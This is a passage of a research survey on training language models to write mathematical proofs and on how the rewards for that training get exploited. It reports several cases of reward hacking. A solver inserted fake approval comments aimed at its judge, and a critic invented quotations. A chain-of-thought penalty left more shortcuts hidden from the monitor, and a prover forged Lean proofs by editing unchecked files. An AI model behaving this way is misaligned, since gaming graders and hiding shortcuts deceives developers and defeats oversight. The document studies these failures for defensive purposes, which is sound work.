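The placement of these rewards strongly affected accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 93.67% accuracy when each passage got its own reward, 90.76% when every reward applied to the whole response, and 72.75% when the researchers swapped the rewards of the "true" and "false" passages.

But the passage rewards gained only about one point over rewarding just the final answer and layout, which gave 92.70%. That difference is roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions and could be chance. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the facts and rules in formal language, which raised accuracy from 80.70% to 90.00% before any reinforcement learning. Training this Qwen model with random rewards then raised accuracy to 91.94%. Random rewards had also improved a Qwen model in the earlier experiments on mathematics.

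These scores also count right answers, so they are weak evidence about validity. The passage arguing that the facts don't settle the question has no formal proof. Its reward depends on whether the conclusion matches the answer key and fits the rest of the response, so a bad argument for "unknown" can still earn the full reward.

### Judging whole proofs without an expert

Instead of judging proofs, one can turn each proof problem into a problem with a short answer, such as finding the best constant in an inequality rather than proving the inequality. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, tested whether such problems still require a proof. They told an undergraduate with modest competition experience not to work out complete proofs. By trying special values, the student got 84% right on one converted set with a one-minute limit. On another set, where the task was to decide whether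 a theorem was true or false, the student got 70% right in five minutes by looking for counterexamples. A policy trained on these converted problems can therefore earn much of the reward by guessing well.

Yang and colleagues instead trained a verifier to read a whole proof and return "true" or "false". They used several methods to get enough wrong proofs that looked right. One was to hide key steps of a human proof and have a language model fill them in, which often left subtle errors in an otherwise convincing argument. Three language models then made five checks of each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five checks agreed. People checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model, and the researchers dropped any combination where people and models disagreed too often. This produced about 21,000 labelled proofs.

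The largest version of the verifier, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of proofs correctly on a test that experts had labelled, up from 72.5% before training. GPT-5-mini scored 74.6% on the same test. On a separate collection of proofs, the verifier scored 81.3%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3. The researchers used the verifier to choose among finished proofs and didn't train a prover against it, so it hasn't been tested against a prover that learns to produce proofs it misjudges.

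The unanimity rule makes the labels cleaner but removes the proofs that are hardest to judge. Worse, if all three models miss an error, the flawed proof enters the training set labeled as correct, unless humans catch the error in the samples they check.

Yang and colleagues also ran into the problem of right verdicts with bad reasons. During long training runs, their verifier's accuracy suddenly collapsed and its reasoning became repetitive and incoherent. They suspect that incoherent reasoning sometimes reached the right verdict by luck and earned reward. They added a second language model to read the verifier's reasoning and withhold the reward when the reasoning was repetitive, contained irrelevant text or rushed to a conclusion. This helped keep training stable. But the second model was told to ignore the mathematics, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it would accept a fluent explanation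 of a fault that doesn't exist.

### A small prover and a detailed marking scheme

The simplest design uses one grader model and a good marking scheme. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a prover with only 4 billion parameters this way. They first had the model imitate 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, including wrong ones. Then they ran GRPO, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring each proof from 0 to 7. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro had written a marking scheme that listed milestones worth points, common claims worth nothing, and specific point deductions.

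| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With a long search at test time | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

The first two tests consist of proofs, which Gemini 3 Pro marked. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the score on one and raised the other by 11.6 points. The third test has final answers that a program can check, and the score there rose by ten points. This rise is useful evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high marks from graders, because that skill alone would not be expected to produce more correct answers, and none of the training problems asked for an answer alone.

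An experienced evaluator from the team also read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini on most of them, found its grading occasionally a little generous, and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking. Their scores differed widely on one proof, in which the version with search used a long calculation to answer a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO. The evaluator rejected the proof because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't regard this as an exploit, because other models often tried similar calculations on that problem.

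The training reward came from GPT-OSS-20B, though, not Gemini, so comparing GPT-OSS-20B's marks with the evaluator's would test more directly whether the policy had learned to exploit that grader. Even so, the outcome differs from MiniMax's M2 run, which also used one grader and a rubric but produced many highly scored proofs with gaps. Possible reasons include QED-Nano's better start, its lists of worthless claims and its smaller policy. QED-Nano didn't use MiniMax's own remedy of taking the lowest mark from three graders.

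The imitation stage caused a fault that no grader had rewarded. Its examples had at most 45,000 tokens each, but the model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially in failed attempts, repeating itself or wandering until it reached its length limit. Qu and colleagues describe this as copying the surface form of long proofs. Reinforcement learning with a pretty good reward shortened the responses and made the model less prone to writing text that only resembled a proof.

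### Training a verifier on errors meant to fool it

A verifier that has seen only accidental errors may fail when a policy begins to search for the verifier's weaknesses. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prepared a verifier for this by training another model to fool it. This model, the prover, was a large language model that solved grade-school word problems. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The verifier was a smaller model, pretrained in the main experiment with about a thousandth of the prover's computation.

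At the start of each training round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all the earlier provers. They then trained the prover against it. In theory, if the prover can be any function, the game has a stable outcome exactly when the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one. Real models fall short of this, but the verifiers became harder to fool. With a verifier ten times larger than the main one, no new attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round.

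The reward that worked best gave −1 to any solution less convincing than average, whether or not it was correct. A stricter alternative, which rewarded convincingness only if the solution was right or wrong as its role required, worked less well. The method needs wrong solutions to look like right ones, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the stricter reward the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about correctness.

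The researchers also trained a prover on correct final answers alone. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether the solutions were right. Training against the small verifier kept solutions as easy to judge as at the start, but the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained on answers alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

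Meanwhile, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. For example, it might make a single mistake in turning a problem's wording into an equation. The contractors also became worse at spotting its errors, although this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer would release only the helpful prover, but the same training also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

The method requires known answers, which the researchers used to decide which solutions were correct. It also failed to make the verifier more robust over the rounds when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. This is a concern for systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model learns both to write proofs and to check them.

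### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Debate training uses an opponent but doesn't require known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to AIME. The same model acted as both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the real answers only to measure the results.

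Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Reward rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver began to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, as if someone had already approved the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all at 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

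| Training | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer comparison | 77.3% |

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is more valuable than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But some of the stability may come from slower learning. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy may have had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses by a given step.

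The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues had to penalise critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training. Even under the limit, the critic learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

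When the researchers gave the critic the right answers during training, it learned to classify solutions accurately but made slow progress at persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which a solver became more accurate while its critic fooled the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the results differ partly because the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model.

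Debate has not yet passed a test on proofs. The judge's task was to decide whether the final answer was right, so a solver that reached the right number through an invalid argument was supposed to win. A critic that exposed the invalid step would have gained nothing if the judge decided correctly. Keeping the same protocol but asking the judge whether every step is justified might reward sound reasoning more directly, but the researchers would then need experts to measure whether it had worked.

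One idea that needed fewer resources was to require the solver to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, but this led to a lower peak and a rapid decline. A layout that makes reasoning easier to check doesn't help if the solver can still manipulate the judge.

### Auditing the accepted answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Audit Where Hacks Pay*) studied which accepted responses to audit when the stronger verifier takes too many resources to run on all of them. They trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on two programming tasks with known loopholes. In the first, the model could define its own test function, which the weak verifier then ran. In the second, it could change the target number its arithmetic was supposed to reach. The stronger verifier ran the real tests in the first task and checked the original target in the second.

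The method relies on how GRPO distributes credit. In a group of K responses, of which the weak verifier accepts k, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)].

With 16 responses, this is 3.75 if only one passes, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if fifteen pass. An accepted error therefore has the most influence when few other responses pass, and such groups also take little work to audit. Shurun Li and colleagues start with the groups that have the fewest passes and continue until they have checked a fixed fraction of all accepted responses.

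The size of the penalty for an error also matters. In the first task, an accepted response earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every accepted response in a group is wrong and the audit lowers their rewards to 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers instead gave each error −2.5, as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. This reverses the original advantages in such a group, so training makes the errors less likely.

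At the start of the first experiment, 24.2% of responses exploited the loophole. The researchers audited up to a third of the accepted responses:

- Without audits, the share rose to 53.4% late in training.
- With audits of groups in random order, it ended between 36% and 52% in three runs.
- With audits of the groups with the fewest passes, it fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, using roughly half as many audits as the random method.

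On the second task, the method came within about two points of the accuracy achieved by auditing every accepted response, using 28% as many audits. The researchers also tried auditing accepted responses at random and increasing the penalty for each error found to make up for the errors that the audits missed. This also suppressed the exploit, but the extra randomness left the model 6 to 12 points less accurate than the main method. On the first task, an audit budget of 20% was enough, but a budget of 10% failed, with 40% and 45% of responses still using the loophole in two runs.

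For proofs, there is another reason to start with the groups that have few passes. If only one attempt in 16 passes, the problem is probably hard, so that attempt is more likely to be a bluff than a passing attempt on an easy problem. The stronger verifier for proofs would be an expert or a much more careful grader, and the amount of work would be a serious obstacle. One run on the second task needed 1,498 audits for 40 training steps. At an hour per proof, that would be about 1,500 hours of expert work for a very short run.

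The experiments also depend on the stronger verifier being reliable. The audits discourage only the errors it catches, so the policy can still make the ones it misses. Shurun Li and colleagues began with models that already used the loophole and followed them for only 40 steps, so it's unknown whether the models would start using it again later.

### Penalising the chain of thought

Most of these methods grade text that the model writes for a reader, such as a proof, a self-assessment or a critique. In DeepSeekMath-V2 the self-assessment is part of the final response, and in the debate experiments neither the judge nor the opponent saw the hidden chain of thought. If the chain of thought were graded too, a model penalized for writing "I'll check three cases and assume the pattern holds" might stop taking that shortcut, but it could also keep taking it and leave the sentence out.

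Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

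These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall in vocabulary would then greatly overstate how far the behaviour had changed. A developer who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for such words would have seen an apparent improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

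In a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore a likely cause of the drop in mentions in the penalized run. It's less clear that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since models often learn shortcuts without any pressure on their reasoning.

The same risk applies to rewards for mathematical reasoning, including the rubric reward that Mang and colleagues used against miracle steps. A policy could learn to derive its results, or it could keep guessing and learn to write a derivation afterwards. A valid derivation written after a guess would still serve someone who only needs the proof, but it wouldn't show a developer how the model found its answer.

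## Does a formal proof checker remove the problem?

A policy can learn to write arguments with gaps that graders overlook. The proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a missing step, however well the surrounding text hides it, so training on Lean's results should stop rewarding arguments that only look valid. But Lean checks a formal statement, and someone has to make sure that statement matches the intended claim.

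### What Lean's kernel guarantees

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries of the form "A" and "A implies B". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) points out that mathematicians accepted this definition but don't write their papers that way. They leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in, and a bluff can go unnoticed in those gaps.

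Lean's logic is more elaborate than Hilbert's, but its formal proofs are just as explicit. A person or a model writes a proof as a series of commands, and Lean expands them into one large expression. Lean's kernel then checks whether this expression proves the statement. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is equally valid whether it came from an unreliable model or a mathematician.

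If the kernel works correctly, its approval means the formal statement follows from the axioms. Most mathematics in Lean depends on three standard axioms. A writer can add others, or use the word "sorry" to leave a step unproved, but Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, including such gaps.

Once Lean's kernel has accepted a complete proof, people still need to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, but not the lemmas in between. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) note in *ProofVMM*, which describes a system for grading Lean proofs, that even a bizarre or trivial lemma can't make the final theorem false at that point.

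### A valid proof of a different statement

Suppose someone wants to prove that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all nonnegative real numbers a and b. In an example from Mickus and Petkevičius, an AI agent instead writes a formal statement that requires both numbers to be at least 1. Lean accepts a proof of this statement, but the statement doesn't cover cases such as a = 1/4 and b = 1.

A missing hypothesis can also go unnoticed. In ordinary mathematics, log(x/x) = 0 holds only if x isn't zero, because division by zero is undefined. But functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, sets both x/0 and log 0 to 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof of log(x/x) = 0 for every real x. In another case, an agent wrote 12^(1/7), and Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1 instead of about 1.43.

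A default value can even replace an object that doesn't exist. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines m as the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 always solves the equation. But Mathlib's operator for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets m to 0 and accepts theorems about 1/(m + 1) as if the definition made sense.

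Three questions about a formal proof therefore need separate answers:

| Question | How to answer it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal proof valid? | Run the kernel, preferably several kernels | A bug in the checking software |
| Does the formal statement match the intended claim? | Read the statement and its definitions | An extra hypothesis |
| Does the written argument match the formal proof? | Compare the two step by step | A faulty written proof next to a sound formal one |

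The last failure can easily happen with the faulty induction about powers of ten. A model that has to translate it into Lean could drop the induction and find another proof that each power of ten is one more than a multiple of 9. Lean would accept the new proof, so the theorem would be certain, but the written proof would still be wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof.

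### What happened when Lean's verdict was the reward

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat Team (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 560-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems jumped. The team investigated and found that the model had learned to produce fake proofs.

The team traced the fault to the software around Lean rather than to the kernel. This software checked that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it didn't inspect the rest of the file, which the model could edit. The team wrote a stricter check that did, and restarted training from step 80. It then tested two models on 1,024 training problems, one trained with the faulty reward and one with the repaired reward.

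| Share of proofs that pass | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The proof also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The model trained with the faulty reward produced only 286 proofs that passed every check, compared with 499 from the other model. It looks much better than the other model under the original checks alone, but 71% of its proofs that passed those checks failed the stricter one.

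Both runs continued from step 80, and the only difference the team describes is the repair to the reward. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the faulty check caused the increase in fake proofs, although there was only one run of each kind. The team doesn't report how the model at step 80 did on the stricter check, so it's unclear whether valid proofs became rarer under the faulty reward or just didn't become more common. Even with the repair, 29% of the second model's proofs that passed the original checks failed the stricter one, perhaps because the model had already learned to write fake proofs by step 80.

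The experiment shows that a sound kernel isn't enough to make a reward sound, because training favours whatever the whole system accepts and the kernel is only one part of that system. It doesn't show that Lean rewards produce persuasive arguments, since a fake proof of this kind only has to get past a program, not a reader.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including in its kernel. He published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. A serious enough bug could let the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A policy that found the bug could then use it to earn the full reward on every problem. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues found that training amplified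 errors that were shared across problems in this way.

The danger that AI agents will exploit bugs in Lean seems theoretical so far. Breitner (2026) wrote in a December blog post, *Riemann con leche*, that he hadn't seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

The usual protection is to export the finished proof and check it with several independently written kernels, in the hope that they don't share a bug. MiniMax took the lowest of three graders' marks for the same reason, but the kernels are a stronger safeguard because they all apply the same precise rules, while language models often overlook the same gap.

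Lean now also comes with a kernel called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. It has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the new kernel still depends partly on the old one. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

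In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. An internal OpenAI system proved that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The system took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise it in Lean. OpenAI published a written proof and the Lean version. Scientific American wrote that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

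Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object that it doesn't verify the written proof, because the two use different arguments in places. They say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

Their clearest example is a bound in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. The lemma concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus and the solution of a differential equation with F on the right-hand side. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker and doesn't prove the paper's bound.

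The reason is how the two proofs add up the waves that make up the solution. Each wave has a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. With m + 4 derivatives of F, the size of a wave in F is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation raises the exponent by 1, and taking m derivatives raises it by m, which leaves (1 + |k|)^−3. The sum of this over all k is finite, because in two dimensions any exponent below −2 gives a finite sum. The Lean proof uses one more derivative of F, so it sums (1 + |k|)^−4 instead.

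The written step appears to be right, and the Lean version is just less economical. The example shows only that the Lean code didn't check the step as written.

The other example is a bound on an integral involving pressure, which both versions use to prove that two solutions must be the same. The written bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature, and the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact. The arguments may have diverged because a formal proof can't rely on a cited result unless someone has formalised it.

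These differences are unsurprising, because a model translating a written proof revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and that test doesn't measure how closely the code follows the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if the written proof is wrong, this procedure gives the model an incentive to find a different proof. That helps settle the theorem, but Lean's approval can then hide the mistake in the written proof.

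The mismatches therefore give no reason to doubt OpenAI's theorem. OpenAI describes the code in its repository as formalisations "of the results presented in" the paper, which is a weaker claim than saying the code translates the paper's argument. But someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in their own work, or learn from how the written proof handles pressure, can't rely on the Lean code for either.

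### Is faithful translation harder than checking?

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the formal statement is already correct and the model only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the model has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, statements and arguments, without changing its meaning.

They argue that no program can do the second task reliably in every case, using a more general version of the "smallest n" example. In this version, a textbook defines m as the smallest n for which a particular polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has no solution in natural numbers. If no such n exists, the definition is meaningless and a faithful translator has to refuse to translate it. But results on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether such equations have solutions, imply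 that no program can tell in general whether m exists, even if it could decide whether any given computer program eventually stops. By contrast, checking a finished formal proof is a routine calculation.

This result matters less in practice than it may seem to. It shows that no translator can always answer and never be wrong across an infinite family of examples. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it is provable, yet mathematicians and models prove many statements. A translator could also write "if such an n exists" into the formal statement, which would leave the question open and show the reader that the text had assumed such an n exists.

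A Meta project gives more direct evidence that faithful translation is difficult in practice. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Lean users examined the results in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry, the model had succeeded only with results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had mostly used other language models to check whether the translations were faithful.

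In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are experienced Lean users, welcome large-scale formalisation in principle. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, and think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One danger is that a single wrong definition can spoil all the later results that depend on it.

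### Audits of published proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that nobody had systematically tested that code by mid-November. It argues that AI-written Lean code is useful evidence only after such tests. By mid-November, OpenAI had also retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

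*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, ICML 2026) audited the files that the developers of three Lean provers had released for miniF2F, a set of competition problems. All 635 published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B passed the basic audit, meaning that they contained no unexpected axioms and no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Eleven of Kimina's 197 proofs failed a stricter audit because they used a command that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The Goedel-Prover-V2 release contained only problem statements, with "sorry" in place of every proof.

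The formal statements were less reliable than the proofs. An automated score flagged 15.2% of the statements for DeepSeek's test problems as not matching the original problems. This rate is close to an earlier estimate by human experts, but the score measures text similarity, so it may have flagged different statements than experts would have. The mismatches are also weak evidence about the prover, because the formal statements come from the benchmark.

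Mickus and Petkevičius audited a collaborative project to prove that computers can multiply whole numbers faster than the best previously known method. Participants had split the project's ten targets into 289 smaller entries, and the project's website labelled 87.9% of those entries "Proved". Five of the ten targets also had this label, but only three of them had proofs of the full claim. The proofs for the other two covered only special cases with fixed numbers. All five proofs passed the website's own checks, but a single auditor judged whether the proved statements matched the targets.

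They also watched an AI agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, work on one of the unfinished targets. Over two days it produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none brought the target closer to completion. For several turns it proved facts about 1,152 input vectors, until it checked a project file and found that 1,152 was the number of coefficients in a polynomial. A reward that counted accepted theorems would have encouraged all of this work.

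#### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, shows what a successful check looks like. Levent Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, developed with Claude. Nobody could read that much code, but nobody had to. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied four criteria from the post on Xena:

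1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels accepted it, including con-leche.

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Every zero of the zeta function must have real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics and Mathlib has to assign a default value.

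The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof rather than running Alpöge's code, so nothing hidden in the code could interfere with them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorem depends only on the three standard axioms and that one independent kernel checked the whole export in under 28 minutes.

On Mickus and Petkevičius's scale from 0 to 4, the proof gets a 3 both for its validity and for how well its statement matches the claim. A 4 would require someone to rewrite it to Mathlib's standards and Mathlib's maintainers to review it. Mickus and Petkevičius contrast this success with the changed derivative bound in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But by their rule, the lemmas inside a completed proof don't need an audit, so the changed bound counts against the written paper and not against the formal theorem.

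### Moving the problem to the statement

If the formal statement is fixed before training and the software around Lean is sound, a policy can't earn a reward for an invalid argument, even if the statement is a mistranslation. For example, if the mistranslated statement covers only numbers that are at least 1, a proof of it is still valid, so training rewards sound reasoning about a slightly different claim. Some of the effort may go into useless or trivial theorems, but the policy doesn't learn to write convincing arguments that are invalid.

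A formal proof checker also makes the reward more practical for people to check. In the earlier example of a 300-step run, experts would have had to mark 153,600 proofs. With a proof checker, they would check the formal statements instead, and with 16 responses to each question there are at most 9,600 of those. The statements are usually much shorter than the proofs and can be checked before training starts.

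The problem comes back if a model also writes the formal statements. Lean doesn't check whether a statement is faithful to the original problem, so in practice a language model often does. The LongCat Team used one to filter the formal statements in its training data, and used the same kind of check to test how well its model translated problems. The resulting scores, which reached 100% on miniF2F, may therefore include mistranslations that the judge can't detect.

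Such judges make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the claims that Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled fully formalised had a weakened formal statement. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that really were formalised. A policy rewarded for Lean proofs of statements that such a judge approved could learn to write statements that look faithful but are easier to prove. It would still be exploiting a grader model, but through misleading statements instead of misleading arguments.

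Lean also doesn't check the written explanation that accompanies a formal proof. A model rewarded by Lean could learn to write correct formal proofs and still explain them in prose that skips the hard step. This hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but one who wants to understand why it is true still has to read the prose as carefully as before.

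## Where in mathematics is looking correct good enough?

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose without a formal proof, so readers have to decide how much to trust an argument that looks right. How much they should trust it depends on how often attempts at that kind of problem succeed, and on whether anyone can check the result without following the argument.

### Base rates

Suppose a reader accepts every correct proof and 5% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 attempts are correct, the reader accepts those 500 and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted proofs are correct. If 10 of the 1,000 are correct, the same reader accepts those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted proofs are correct.

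If c is the share of attempts that are correct and f is the false-positive rate, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

c / (c + f(1 − c)).

| Correct attempts | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 3% | 38% | 76% | 97% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

A success rate of 3% is realistic for hard research problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. AI systems had a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each problem in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. If it had written ordinary proofs for all 68, a reader who accepts 5% of wrong proofs would have accepted the two correct ones and about three wrong ones.

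Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, used Lean because checking ordinary proofs is "extremely labor intensive". It had an AI formalise the 18 problem statements that didn't yet have a Lean version, and warns that some of these formalisations may contain errors.

The table also uses a fixed false-positive rate, but training against the reader can raise that rate. If 10% of attempts are correct, an increase in the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% would cut the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 69% to 18%.

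### Long proofs

If a proof has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. For a 90% chance, each step has to be right about 99.9% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since one early misunderstanding can spoil many of them, and some wrong steps are easy to repair. But long proofs still need very reliable steps.

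Length also affects how easily a reader catches a wrong proof. Suppose the reader notices each wrong step half the time, never objects to a right one, and rejects a proof after noticing a single error. For proofs of 100 steps, the results are:

| Each step is right | Proofs that are sound | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.6% | 7% | 7% |
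| 99% of the time | 37% | 38% | 60% |
| 99.9% of the time | 90% | 49% | 95% |

The weakest writer makes about five errors per proof, so the reader nearly always notices at least one. The best writer's wrong proofs usually contain a single error, which the reader misses about half the time. As the writer improves, wrong proofs get harder to catch, even though accepted proofs become much more likely to be correct.

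A mathematician who finds AI errors harder to spot than a year ago may be seeing the effect of training on a fallible verifier. But errors would also be harder to spot if the models had just become better at mathematics, without any reward for looking correct.

### Results that a reader can check directly

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 isn't prime by giving its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two numbers, so it doesn't matter how Cole found them or whether his reasoning was sound.

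Many short answers can't be checked by substituting them back into the problem. The answer to the AIME problem about rhombuses is 480, the greatest number with a certain property, and showing that no greater number works takes an argument. A developer can check such an answer against an answer key, but someone working on an unsolved problem has no key to use.

Counterexamples are often easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other positive fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

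27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

which a pocket calculator can confirm. If a model proposes a wrong counterexample of this kind, the mistake costs a few seconds.

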